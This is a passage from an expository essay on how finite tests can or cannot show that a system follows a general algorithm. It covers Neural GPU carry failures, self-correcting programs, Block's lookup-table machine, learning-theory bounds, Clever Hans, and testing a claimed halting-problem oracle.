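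Suppose a program adds correctly except that it drops any carry after 28 columns. With 30-bit numbers, it fails only when a carry passes through all 29 columns above the lowest. A million random tests have a 99.95% chance of missing this error, and the tester would need about 1.5 billion for an even chance of finding it. If the million tests all passed, the tester could correctly conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate is below three in a million, but the program would still give wrong answers for 2<sup>29</sup> pairs of numbers, more than half a billion.

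A tester who knows how carrying works can find this program's error with one test, adding 1 to 1,073,741,823. That number is thirty 1s in binary, so the carry passes through every column. The sum should be 1,073,741,824, but the program gets it wrong.

Something similar happened to the Neural GPU, an early neural network for learning arithmetic from examples. It places the two numbers in a grid of cells and repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours by the same learned rule, with more rounds for longer inputs. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained it to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits. Their best networks made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. An earlier type of network they ran for comparison got 88% of 100-bit sums right and none of the 200-bit ones. But each of their searches covered 729 Neural GPUs, and usually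 only a few of these worked at 2,000 bits.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, tested networks on sums that random testing rarely produces. The networks got more than 99% of random sums right at lengths far beyond those in training, but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 bits. Networks trained on additional examples with 20-digit carries usually handled carries of that length, but not carries of 30 digits.

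Price and colleagues also trained a network for decimal addition from 1,121 different random starting points, and measured how long a carry had to be before the network failed more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, the limit was between seven and nine digits. The highest limit was 112 digits. They estimated that finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take about 200 million attempts.

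These results help in choosing a prior. None of the 1,121 networks could carry indefinitely, so by the rule of three, at most about 0.27% of networks trained this way could. If another such network passes 1,000 random 100-digit sums, it very probably still loses long carries, because nearly all of the 1,121 would pass too.

Multiplication had similar gaps. A network could multiply random 100-digit numbers with an error rate below 1% and still make mistakes when multiplying single digits with 99 leading zeros. One network got 38 of the 100 possible pairs wrong.

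### Statistical and exact learning

The Neural GPU did well by the usual standard of machine learning, a low error rate on new examples drawn at random in the same way as the training examples. Researchers call learning to this standard statistical learning. In exact learning, the learner has to get every input right. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that success at statistical learning doesn't imply success at exact learning. They prove lower bounds on the number of examples a statistical learner needs to do reasonably well at exact learning, and some of these bounds apply to transformers trained by the standard methods.

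Choosing training examples instead of drawing them at random can make exact learning easier. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, build the training set from templates for the small steps of a calculation. A test input can combine many of these steps. The number of templates grows in proportion to the number of bits, while the number of possible input pairs grows exponentially, reaching 4<sup>10</sup>, about a million, for 10-bit numbers. The researchers show that an idealised two-layer network, which represents the average behaviour of extremely wide ones, can learn to add exactly from this training set.

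The step-by-step records that Papazov and colleagues used have a similar advantage. In a record of column addition, a long carry consists of the same short step repeated many times, so a network can learn that step from three-digit sums. Because of the Neural GPU's failures, the researchers also tested their networks on numbers made of a single repeated digit. To add two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s, a network has to take more than 50 million correct steps in a row, and several did. Other networks multiplied 1,000-digit numbers after training on numbers of at most five digits.

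Papazov and colleagues also constructed controllers that reproduce every record of binary arithmetic within the training lengths but stop too early on longer numbers. These are rivals of the "right up to *N*, then wrong" kind, and no amount of training data at those lengths could exclude them. They are not much more complicated than the correct controllers. The false controller needs 14 states for addition, compared with 11 for the correct one, and 38 for multiplication, compared with 32.

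Many of the trained networks were large enough to represent the false controllers, but in each group of larger networks, five of the six training set-ups still produced networks that reached the limit of the tests. Training therefore seems to favour rules that keep working, though Papazov and colleagues leave the reason open. Such a tendency would justify a much higher prior for "always right" than the Neural GPU's record does, at least for networks trained this way.

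Papazov and colleagues also trained networks to simulate other Turing machines, using 75 records from five programs with inputs of at most five symbols. One of these networks simulated those five programs, and five others that were not in its training data, on inputs of 500 symbols. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote a proof that the controller extracted from this network correctly simulates every binary Turing machine on every non-empty binary input.

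### Correcting a program with its own answers

For some functions, a program that is usually right can be used to get reliable answers to every question. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, developed a method that replaces the original question with random ones and combines the program's answers. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains the method using the example of finding remainders.

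Suppose a program is supposed to find the remainder when a number from 0 to 7,167 is divided by 7. It is wrong on 1% of these numbers, including 5,000. To correct its answer for 5,000, we pick a random number in the range, say 3,141, and subtract it from 5,000 to get 1,859. We then give the program both numbers. If it gets both right, it answers 5 and 4. These add up to 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, the right answer for 5,000.

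If the random number is larger than 5,000, we add 7,168 to the difference to bring it back into the range. This doesn't affect the remainder, because 7,168 is a multiple of 7. With 6,000, for example, the second number is 6,168. Both leave a remainder of 1, so the answer is again 2.

The second number is just as random as the first, because each possible first number gives a different second one. So the program has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, and the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. If we repeat this 11 times with new random numbers and take the most common answer, it can be wrong only if at least six rounds are wrong, which has a probability of less than three in 100 million. This holds for every number in the range, including those the program always gets wrong.

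The method still works if the program is wrong on as many as a fifth of the numbers, but it needs more rounds. Each round then has up to a 40% chance of being wrong, so even 101 rounds can still leave about a 2% chance that most of them are wrong.

The rounds are independent because we choose the random numbers ourselves. Engineers have also sought independent answers by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helps less than one might expect, because a question that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. With random splitting, it doesn't matter where the program's errors are, as long as they are few.

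The method has several requirements:

- There must be an easy way to calculate the answer to any question from the answers to random ones. Warmbrand calls this property random self-reducibility.
- The program must be right on a large enough share of the inputs, with every input in the range counted equally.
- The program's answers can't depend on what we asked before.
- The splitting and combining have to be easier than the original task, and we have to be able to rely on them.

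Addition fails the last of these, since combining the answers would itself require addition. Multiplication is a better candidate. To multiply *x* by *y*, we split each into two random parts, ask the program for the four products of a part of *x* with a part of *y*, and add them up. If a sum of parts goes past the end of the range, we also correct for that, using only addition, subtraction and digit shifts. When the program is wrong on at most one pair in 16, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time. According to Warmbrand, 12 ln(1/*β*) rounds are enough for an error probability of at most *β*, so 166 rounds are enough for one in a million.

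The corrector would suit the Neural GPU. A network might fail to multiply 2 by 3 when each digit has 99 zeros in front of it, but the corrector would use the network only to multiply random 100-digit numbers, which the network gets wrong less than 1% of the time. Each round would then be wrong less than 4% of the time, and the most common answer of 11 rounds would be wrong less than two times in a million.

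The method also includes a way to check that the program is right often enough, without a trusted source of answers. For remainders, the tester picks two random numbers and checks that the program's answer for their sum equals the remainder of the sum of its two separate answers. A program that always answers 0 would pass this test, so the tester also checks that adding 1 to a random number adds 1 to the answer, or takes it from 6 back to 0.

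For multiplication with remainders, Warmbrand gives a version of the test that very probably passes a program with an error rate of at most 1 in 864 and very probably fails one with an error rate of 1 in 16 or more. A program with an error rate between these may pass or fail. At 99% confidence, the main part of the test takes about 6,900 rounds.

Neither the test nor the correction shows that the program follows a general procedure. A table of products with a few misprints would pass the test, and the corrector would repair its errors. A program that works only up to some size can pass at every smaller size. But a user who needs an answer at a larger size can first run the test again at that size. If the program passes, the user can rely on it there without establishing that it works at every size.

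## Inference to the best explanation and the lookup table

Suppose a box gives the right sum for 1,000 pairs of numbers of many different lengths, none of which it has been given before. Most people would conclude that it has a general algorithm for addition. Its successes would be surprising if it could handle only special cases, but expected if it had a general algorithm. People therefore accept the general algorithm because it best explains the record, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation.

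The less of the domain a box's special cases cover, the more surprising its successes are. A box with stored answers or narrow methods for half of the possible questions, and nothing for the rest, has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random questions. A box whose special cases cover 99.9% of the questions has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random ones.

Right answers to small questions can't distinguish a general algorithm from a box that fails on questions above a certain size. Someone who still prefers the general algorithm must think it explains the successes better.

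### Harman and Lipton

Gilbert Harman introduced the name in *The Inference to the Best Explanation* (1965). He argued that we infer that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. Several hypotheses could usually explain the evidence, so we must be able to reject the others first. Detectives reason this way about suspects, physicists about atoms, and everybody about what other people are thinking. Harman gave no exact measure of "better" but mentioned simplicity, plausibility and how much a hypothesis explains.

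Harman also argued that ordinary induction is a case of the same inference. When we infer "all the answers will be right" from "all the answers so far were right", we assume that the general claim explains the record better than alternatives such as somebody choosing the questions to make the box look good. The induction is justified only if that assumption is justified.

Peter Lipton's *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991) distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, which is the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power" is likely but explains almost nothing, while a conspiracy theory can explain a great deal and be very unlikely. If "best" meant "likeliest", the advice to infer the best explanation would only tell us to believe what is probably true. Lipton proposes that we use loveliness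 as a guide to likeliness.

If a box gets 1,000 sums right, the hypothesis that it carries correctly is a good explanation, because the same few steps account for every answer. The hypothesis that it carries correctly up to 400 digits and then fails also accounts for them, but the limit doesn't help explain what the tester has seen. If the tester knows that the box has room for only 400 digits, however, the second explanation is better.

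Lipton also held that we usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. Such contrasts can help a tester choose questions. Carrying and the guessing program from the first section both explain why a box answers 300 + 400 with 700, but only carrying explains why it answers 5,000 + 3 with 5,003 rather than 5,000.

Lipton discusses two objections to this account. Loveliness may depend on who is judging, and we have no guarantee that we live in the loveliest possible world. The doubling rule in the circle puzzle illustrates the second objection, since it is lovely but wrong.

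### Block's machine

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would pass without any intelligence. Its programmers list every possible conversation, up to an hour of typing, in which everything one side says makes sense. To keep the machine's personality consistent, they might write the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.

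When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The list of stored conversations is finite because people can type only finitely many different texts in an hour.

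This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, not just to what the judge does type. Block thinks it still has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that this capacity is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its responses.

Block's machine, like the table program on pairs below 1,000, is correct on its whole finite domain but isn't general. It shows that right answers don't guarantee a general ability, though they could still be good evidence of one. Block also relies on evidence that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. When a critic asks how we know that people aren't such machines, Block replies that nobody can seriously believe that someone recorded our conversations long ago and put them in our brains, and that experiments in cognitive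 psychology count heavily against the idea.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, recounts a dispute about whether intelligence is the best explanation for passing the Turing test. James Moor argued in 1976 that passing would be good inductive evidence of intelligence. Douglas Stalker replied that a better explanation would be that the machine was following a particular computational procedure, and Moor answered that intelligence explains the result at least as well. Shieber doubts that anyone can rank "the machine is intelligent" against "the machine is looking up its replies" without begging the question, but we can calculate whether a table large enough to pass the test could exist.

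### How large the table would have to be

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque replaces conversation with addition. A person who can't add sits in a room with a book and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and eventually reaches an entry that gives the sum.

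Book A needs (10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>200</sup> entries. Levesque assumes the universe has 10<sup>100</sup> atoms, far more than the usual estimate of about 10<sup>80</sup>, but even then each atom would have to hold 10<sup>100</sup> entries, which no physical system can do. A smaller table wouldn't help, because one with 10<sup>20</sup> entries would cover only one list in 10<sup>180</sup> and would almost certainly fail on the first random question.

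Book B is a pamphlet containing the 100 sums of two single digits and instructions for using them column by column, with carries. Levesque argues that someone who memorised it would know how to add, even if they had never heard of addition.

Books with large tables can also teach addition. The user of Book C has a device that stores all 10<sup>20</sup> sums of two ten-digit numbers, and uses it repeatedly to add up the list. Levesque counts this as adding because it is ordinary column addition in base 10<sup>10</sup> instead of base 10. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device would give the answer in one step, and Levesque would not say its user could add. The difference is that we could easily adapt Books B and C to longer lists and longer numbers.

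A lookup table for conversation would run out of space before it covered a full minute of talk. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes people speak 200 words a minute and each word carries about five bits. At that rate, about 17 bits a second, each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

| Storage | Longest conversation the table could cover |
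|---|---|
| The whole universe, one bit in every cube 1.6 × 10<sup>−35</sup> metres wide | about 37 seconds |
| The same density, but near enough for signals to arrive in time | about 27 seconds |
| A sphere with a one-mile radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | about 5.6 seconds |

A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds to the first figure.

Shieber combines the limit on storage with a sampling argument. A box that would answer less than half of all questions correctly has less than one chance in 10<sup>27</sup> of answering 750 out of 1,000 random ones correctly. A long test can therefore establish that a box has a broad ability to answer questions, and the limit on storage rules out the possibility that it has memorised its answers. Shieber claims only that this defeats Block's argument against the Turing test, and allows that other arguments against it may succeed.

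Block anticipated the objection that the machine would be too large, and roughly estimated 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations for an hour-long test. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. Shieber agrees that the machine is conceivable, so Block and the critics are answering different questions. A tester who wants to explain the behaviour of an actual machine can ignore machines that could not exist in a universe like ours.

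In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) uses the lookup table against the claim that no computer could pass the Turing test. The table is finite, so some program could pass, and the claim can be true only if every such program needs impossibly large resources. Aaronson is more hesitant about the idea that a compact program would have a mind while a table with the same behaviour would not. On that view, having a mind would depend on whether a program's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

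Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, infer that human minds must compress information, since people can hold conversations and a lookup table that could do so would be too large to exist. They consider compression necessary for a mind but not sufficient, because a compressed image file has no mind.

### Compact programs that are still wrong

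The size calculations rule out pure storage, in which a system holds a separate answer to every question in a very large domain. They also show that a partial table would almost certainly fail a random test unless its maker knew the questions. They do not rule out a system as compact as Book B that gives some wrong answers.

For example, when we add twenty ten-digit numbers, a column can total as much as 199, so we may have to carry as much as 19. Suppose a faulty version of Book B never carries more than 15. Fewer than one random list in 100,000 requires a larger carry, so this version would very probably pass a test of 1,000 random lists. But it would get more than 10<sup>190</sup> of the possible lists wrong. It would add twenty copies of 9,999,999,999 and get 195,555,555,550 instead of 199,999,999,980.

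Levesque concludes that anything that gets all 10<sup>200</sup> lists right must be adding, so the faulty version isn't a counterexample. But nobody can observe all 10<sup>200</sup> answers. A tester who has seen 1,000 of them can rule out a table but can't tell Book B from its faulty version.

A partial algorithm could add all of these lists correctly and fail on eleven-digit numbers. Book B covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and Levesque says we extend a courtesy to its user when we say they can add. The courtesy is reasonable because one more page would make the book general. When we can't read the instructions, we don't know whether a similar change would make them general.

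Block suggests combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords and turning the user's remarks into questions. Such a hybrid might do as well as most people, who get bored in long tests and lose track of the conversation. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) excludes hybrids from the thought experiment by requiring the table to be exhaustive. That requirement keeps the philosophical question clear, but real systems don't have to meet it, and researchers have found collections of heuristics inside trained neural networks.

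### Why short programs generalise

A short program cannot store many separate answers. So if it gets a large number of random examples right, it is probably using a regularity that also holds for most other examples from the same source. Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning theory made this precise, and Aaronson gives the short proof.

There are 2<sup>*B*</sup> possible programs of *B* bits. Call a program bad if its error rate on questions from some population is more than *ε*. A bad program gets *n* independent random questions right with probability at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is less than exp(−*εn*). The probability that any of the bad programs gets all *n* right is therefore at most 2<sup>*B*</sup> × exp(−*εn*). To keep this below *δ*, we need

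*n* ≥ (*B* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*.

With confidence 1 − *δ*, every program of *B* bits that fits this many examples has an error rate of at most *ε*. For *B* = 1,000, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, the numerator is 693.1 + 3.0 = 696.1, so we need about 69,600 examples.

The guarantee covers all programs of that length at once, so it applies even if someone wrote the program after seeing the examples and their answers. If the program was fixed before the tester drew the questions, its length doesn't matter, so the first term disappears and 300 examples are enough, which matches the rule of three. The other 69,300 are needed only because someone could otherwise choose among 2<sup>1000</sup> programs to fit the examples.

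| Program chosen to fit the examples | Bits | Examples needed for 1% error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very short program | 1,000 | 69,600 |
| A page of text, 2,500 characters | 20,000 | 1.4 million |
| Neural network with a billion 16-bit weights | 16 billion | 1.1 trillion |

A long program may generalise well with far fewer examples, but this bound can't guarantee it.

Program length depends on the language, as we saw with Goodman's "grue". Aaronson points out that changing the language usually adds at most a fixed number of bits, enough to define the old terms in the new language. An extra 100 bits would raise the bound by about 6,900 examples, an increase that matters less as programs get longer.

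The bound doesn't establish full correctness, since the faulty version of Book B is as short as the right one and easily meets a 1% standard. The bound also requires future questions to come from the same population as the examples, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback. It therefore applies to a student who prepares for an exam with last year's questions, but not to a scientist who predicts a new kind of phenomenon. Someone who infers a general algorithm relies on an explanation that reaches beyond the observed kind of case, and Aaronson considers a mathematical theory of such explanations an open problem.

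### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation can only choose among hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Even if we rank them perfectly, the true one may be missing, and the top-ranked one may be the best of a bad lot. Before we believe it, we need a reason to think that the true hypothesis is probably among those we ranked.

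A horse called Clever Hans became famous in Berlin around 1904 for answering questions about arithmetic, spelling and the calendar by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for deliberate signals and found none, which seemed to leave real understanding as the best explanation. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans nearly always failed. Pfungst found that questioners tensed slightly while Hans tapped and moved their heads when he reached the right number, without realising it. A greater variety of questions would not have exposed this cue, because it worked for all of them.

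Block illustrates an overlooked rival explanation with Jones, a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. Jones seems brilliant but only copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. The two games are therefore identical, so Jones must either draw both or win one and lose the other. Someone who suspected the trick could look for that pattern over several matches.

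A more ordinary rival explanation is that the test answers leaked. The limits on storage don't help against this, because a cheating program has to store only the test. A thousand lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, with their sums, fit in less than 100 kilobytes. The bound for short programs does help if the program has no outside source to consult, since 1,000 bits can't hold the answers to 69,600 unrelated questions. A tester can also prevent the problem by writing new questions after the box is sealed.

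In *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), Lipton replied that van Fraassen can't grant that scientists rank hypotheses reliably and also deny that the truth is likely to be among them. Scientists rank hypotheses with the help of background theories, and their rankings would be unreliable if those theories were badly wrong. They chose those theories from earlier lists of hypotheses, so if their rankings are reliable now, the earlier lists must often have contained something close to the truth.

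Lipton also noted that we can compare a hypothesis with its negation, and one of the two must be true. This is hard to apply to a box because "it has no general algorithm" covers countless possibilities, including some nobody has thought of. A tester therefore can't easily say how probable 1,000 right answers would be if the box had no general algorithm.

Stathis Psillos replied in *On Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Reasoning* (1996) that background knowledge often reduces the candidates to a few. He added that the objection also threatens van Fraassen's own view, on which we may believe that a theory is right about everything observable without believing its account of hidden causes. A theory that is right about everything observable could also be missing from the candidates. Similarly, a tester who won't infer that a box carries digits, because there may be rival explanations nobody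 has thought of, has the same reason not to infer that its next million answers will be right.

Both replies depend on good background knowledge. We know how engineers build pocket calculators, so we can safely infer that a new one carries digits. The commission in Berlin knew a great deal about horses and circus tricks but did not think of unconscious signals. An unfamiliar kind of system brings a greater risk of a bad lot, so a tester has more reason to look for new rival explanations before adding more questions of the same type.

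### Over-attribution

People readily see understanding where there is none. Block recounts that Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, the program he had written. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) discusses several researchers who worry about this tendency, including Gary Marcus. Marcus describes a program that learned the video game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall. A popular video claimed the program had realised that digging a tunnel through the wall was the best technique. But such programs often fail after small changes to a game, so Marcus denies that it had learned what a wall or a tunnel is. Go programs that play better than any human have also lost to simple strategies that exploit a gap in what they learned.

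Rushing thinks that these researchers rely on a rule that behavioural tests are no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability. The reason would be some marker in the system, such as symbolic representations or a connection between its words and the world. Rushing states the rule as four conditions on probabilities:

- Passing a test, taken alone, doesn't change the probability that a system has the ability.
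- Among systems with the marker, passing makes the ability more probable.
- Among systems without the marker, failing makes the ability less probable.
- Among systems that pass, those with the marker are more likely to have the ability.

Together, these imply that a system that fails is more likely to have the marker than one that passes. To see why, suppose the probabilities of having the ability are as follows.

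| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Has the marker | 80% | 60% |
| Lacks the marker | 40% | 20% |

In each row, the probability is higher for systems that pass than for systems that fail. But the first condition requires the overall probability to be the same for both groups, so the marker must be more common among systems that fail. For example, if 75% of failing systems and 25% of passing systems have the marker, both overall probabilities are 50%.

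That result is absurd for anyone who believes that the marker helps produce the ability and that the ability helps produce success. As Rushing puts it, a bin's failure to answer our questions would be a reason to think it has symbolic representations. Rushing therefore rejects the first condition, and with it the rule.

A weaker rule would treat success as slight evidence rather than none. Suppose passing raises the probability that a system has the ability by one percentage point. If half of all systems fail, the probability is only two points higher for systems that pass than for those that fail, and Rushing argues that this leads back to the same absurdity in most cases. The difference can be large only if failures are rare. A difference of 50 points would require that only 2% of systems fail, which would make sophisticated behaviour commonplace.

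The argument against the weaker rule is less decisive. Rushing's own theorem allows success to be evidence for the marker, as long as performance is only weak evidence about ability either among systems with the marker or among those without it. Many critics would happily accept this for systems without the marker. They can also keep a narrower version of the original rule, for systems that we know lack the marker. For example, a program's right answers are some evidence that it follows a general procedure if we haven't looked inside, but no evidence once we have seen that it consists only of a table.

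Rushing recommends that we consider which causal models could produce the behaviour, estimate how probable each model is, and judge the evidence by what the models predict. ELIZA's fluent replies are then weak evidence of understanding, because a short list of keyword tricks predicts them equally well. The method also requires us to change our theories when a system succeeds at something they predicted it couldn't do.

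## Testing a box that claims to solve the halting problem

A box that adds correctly may be following a general algorithm for addition, but a box that answered every halting question correctly could not be following any algorithm, because no program solves the halting problem. If a box said to solve it keeps passing tests, either the box does something no computer can do, or it will be wrong about some program nobody has asked about yet.

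In 1958 the logician Martin Davis asked how we could rule out that someone, perhaps "some extraterrestrial visitors", would one day give us a device that computes a non-computable function. In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) call such a device a hypercomputer and ask how anyone could test it.

Dai (2005) poses the question as a thought experiment in *is induction unformalizable?*. Aliens tell us that some laws of physics are not computable, and that they make boxes that answer one halting question an hour. They give us a free sample and offer to sell more, but forbid us to open any of the boxes. Our best scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people want to buy a box, but an artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It calculates that the probability that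 such boxes exist is zero, and concludes that the sample has been right by chance.

### What each answer allows

Suppose a tester asks the box whether a machine M halts when started on a blank tape. What the tester can find out depends on the box's answer and on whether M actually halts.

| Box's answer | If M halts | If M never halts |
|---|---|---|
| "It halts" | a run eventually confirms the answer | no run refutes the answer, though a proof might |
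| "It never halts" | a run eventually refutes the answer | no run confirms the answer, though a proof might |

No program can calculate in advance how long the tester must wait for a run to end. Some machines never halt, and any theory that proves only true statements will fail to prove this for at least one of them.

If the box answers that M halts, the tester can ask further questions to find out when. The tester first asks whether a program halts if it runs M for two steps and then loops forever unless M has halted. The tester then repeats the question with four steps, eight steps and so on. If the box eventually answers yes, a few more questions narrow the limit down to an exact number of steps, and the tester can run M for that many steps to check the answer.

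A box that wrongly says M halts can avoid exposure by answering no whenever the tester asks whether M halts within a given limit. For example, suppose the box says that the 230-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC halts. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but the box can keep saying that it halts after whatever limit the tester names.

The tester can also use the box to look for proofs. A single question can ask whether a program that searches for a proof that M never halts would itself halt. If the box answers yes, the tester can recover the proof one bit at a time by asking about programs that find the first proof and halt only if a particular bit is 1. An ordinary computer can then check the result. At one question an hour, recovering a million-bit proof would take 114 years.

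Leitsch and colleagues show that there is no computable limit on how long proofs must be. This holds for any undecidable problem for which a proof system proves every correct yes answer and no false ones. If a program could calculate, from the length of a question, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, another program could decide the problem by checking every proof up to that limit.

### Test sets and faster computers

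Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing the box on a finite set of machines, some proven to halt and others proven not to. One wrong answer would show that the box doesn't solve the halting problem. If every answer were right, and the box took no longer on machines with difficult proofs, they think this would at least indicate that it works differently from a program that searches for proofs.

A lookup table would pass this test too. There are 25<sup>12</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, possible 6-state machines with two symbols. At one bit each, the answers would fit in 7.5 petabytes, which a large data centre can hold. Aliens who had worked out whether each of these machines halts, including Antihydra, could have stored the results.

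No table could cover the more than 10<sup>520</sup> machines with 100 states, but a fast ordinary computer could still do well on them. It could run each machine we gave it for a very long time and answer "it never halts" if the machine was still going. Such a box would be wrong only about machines that halt after it stops running them. If the aliens' computers were much faster than ours, we might never find such a machine.

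Finney (2005), replying to Dai, suggests another ordinary explanation, which is that P equals NP and the aliens have a fast method for solving NP problems. P equals NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and whether this is true is still an open question. With such a method, the box could quickly find any proof short enough for us to check. Finney thinks this is much easier to believe than a true halting box. He adds that if the box solves every problem we give it, it's probably worth the money anyway.

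### Interactive proofs

A tester can sometimes check a claim without being able to work out the answer or read a proof. Leitsch and colleagues give an example with two networks of points and lines. A prover claims the networks are different, meaning no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The tester secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are the same, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

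Similar methods exist for every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the question, even if solving it would take the tester far too long. In the LessWrong discussion *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, one contributor points out that aliens who had solved chess could convince us of it without showing us the solution, and would find it surprising if aliens with a halting box could not do the same.

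Another contributor replies that ordinary computation can always find the answers that will satisfy the tester. We can turn this reply into a proof. Suppose a method limits the length of the conversation in advance, passes true claims about halting at least two thirds of the time, and passes false ones at most a third of the time, whatever the prover does. There are only finitely many possible conversations about a given machine, so a program could check them all and calculate the best chance any prover has of passing. The program could then determine whether the claim was true, which would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, no such method can cover all halting questions.

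### Solomonoff induction and zero probability

The artificial intelligence in Dai's story uses Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method treats observations as the output of a universal machine, one that can run any program, when it is fed random bits. The probability that these bits form a particular program of *L* bits is 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the probability. The prior probability of a sequence of observations is the probability that the machine's output begins with it. As observations arrive, programs whose output doesn't match them are ruled out, and the prediction is based on the rest.

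No program prints the right answers to all halting questions. Every program in the mixture therefore disagrees with a true halting box on some question, so the hypothesis that the box is always right has probability zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. Laplace's rule had the same defect, which Jeffreys and Wrinch fixed by giving the general law a positive prior.

Dai considers a similar repair that uses programs for a machine with a built-in halting box. This gives the aliens' claim a positive probability, but a device that solves the halting problem for these stronger machines gets zero. Dai had also proposed replacing programs with descriptions in the language of set theory, giving shorter descriptions more weight. That prior gives zero probability to a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory.

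In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai traces this to Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. Whichever language we choose, it can't describe a device that recognises its truths, yet we would give aliens who claimed to have such a device at least a small chance of being right.

However, the AI's mixture includes programs that run each machine for a very long time before answering. These programs predict the same record on the sample, so the AI doesn't have to attribute that record to chance.

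### Predicting as well as any program

A common defence of Solomonoff induction is that it predicts almost as well as any computable strategy, even when the observations come from an uncomputable source. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the short proof for mixtures of this kind. A forecaster's log loss is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to what happened, so giving the right symbol a probability of one half loses one bit. If a strategy has weight *w* in the mixture, the mixture gives every sequence at least *w* times the probability that the strategy gives it. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the strategy's by at most −log<sub>2</sub> *w* bits. For a strategy with a weight of 2<sup>−500</sup>, that is 500 bits, however long the sequence.

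A contributor to the LessWrong discussion answers this defence with an example about Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a universal machine halts when it is fed random bits. Gregory Chaitin discovered that the first *n* binary digits of Omega are enough to determine which programs of up to *n* bits halt, as Tadaki recounts in *Chaitin's halting probability Ω and halting problems*. To use these digits, we run all programs in parallel and add 2<sup>−*L*</sup> to a total each time a program of *L* bits halts. Once the total reaches the number given by the *n* digits, no other program of up to *n* bits can halt, because it would push the total above Omega.

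In the example, aliens sell us a sheet of paper with what they say are the first 1,000 digits of Omega. We verify a few quickly and a few more over the next generations. No program can predict Omega's digits better than chance in the long run, so the contributor says Solomonoff induction will always give the next digit on the sheet a 50% chance of being correct. But people would become more confident in the sheet with each digit verified.

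The 50% is right only for someone guessing the digits without the sheet, not for someone who has read it and is predicting the results of later checks. A program that stores the sheet and then repeats it needs only a fixed number of extra bits for the instruction to repeat, while one that stores the results of the checks separately needs another bit for each check. After enough matches, the repeating program has much more weight, so the mixture assigns a high probability to the next check matching the sheet as well.

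Solomonoff induction can therefore learn to rely on a halting box when predicting the results of checks. Dai's objection still applies to the claim that the box is right about machines whose halting nobody will ever determine. One participant in the discussion is content with this and prefers to think that Solomonoff induction has beliefs only about future observations. Carnap had similarly retreated from laws to their next instances.

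### Putnam's diagonal argument

Solomonoff induction is itself uncomputable, for a reason that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In 1963 he argued that Carnap's inductive logic could not meet two reasonable requirements at once. In Sterkenburg's version, the requirements are that a predictor should eventually predict every computable sequence correctly and that it should be computable.

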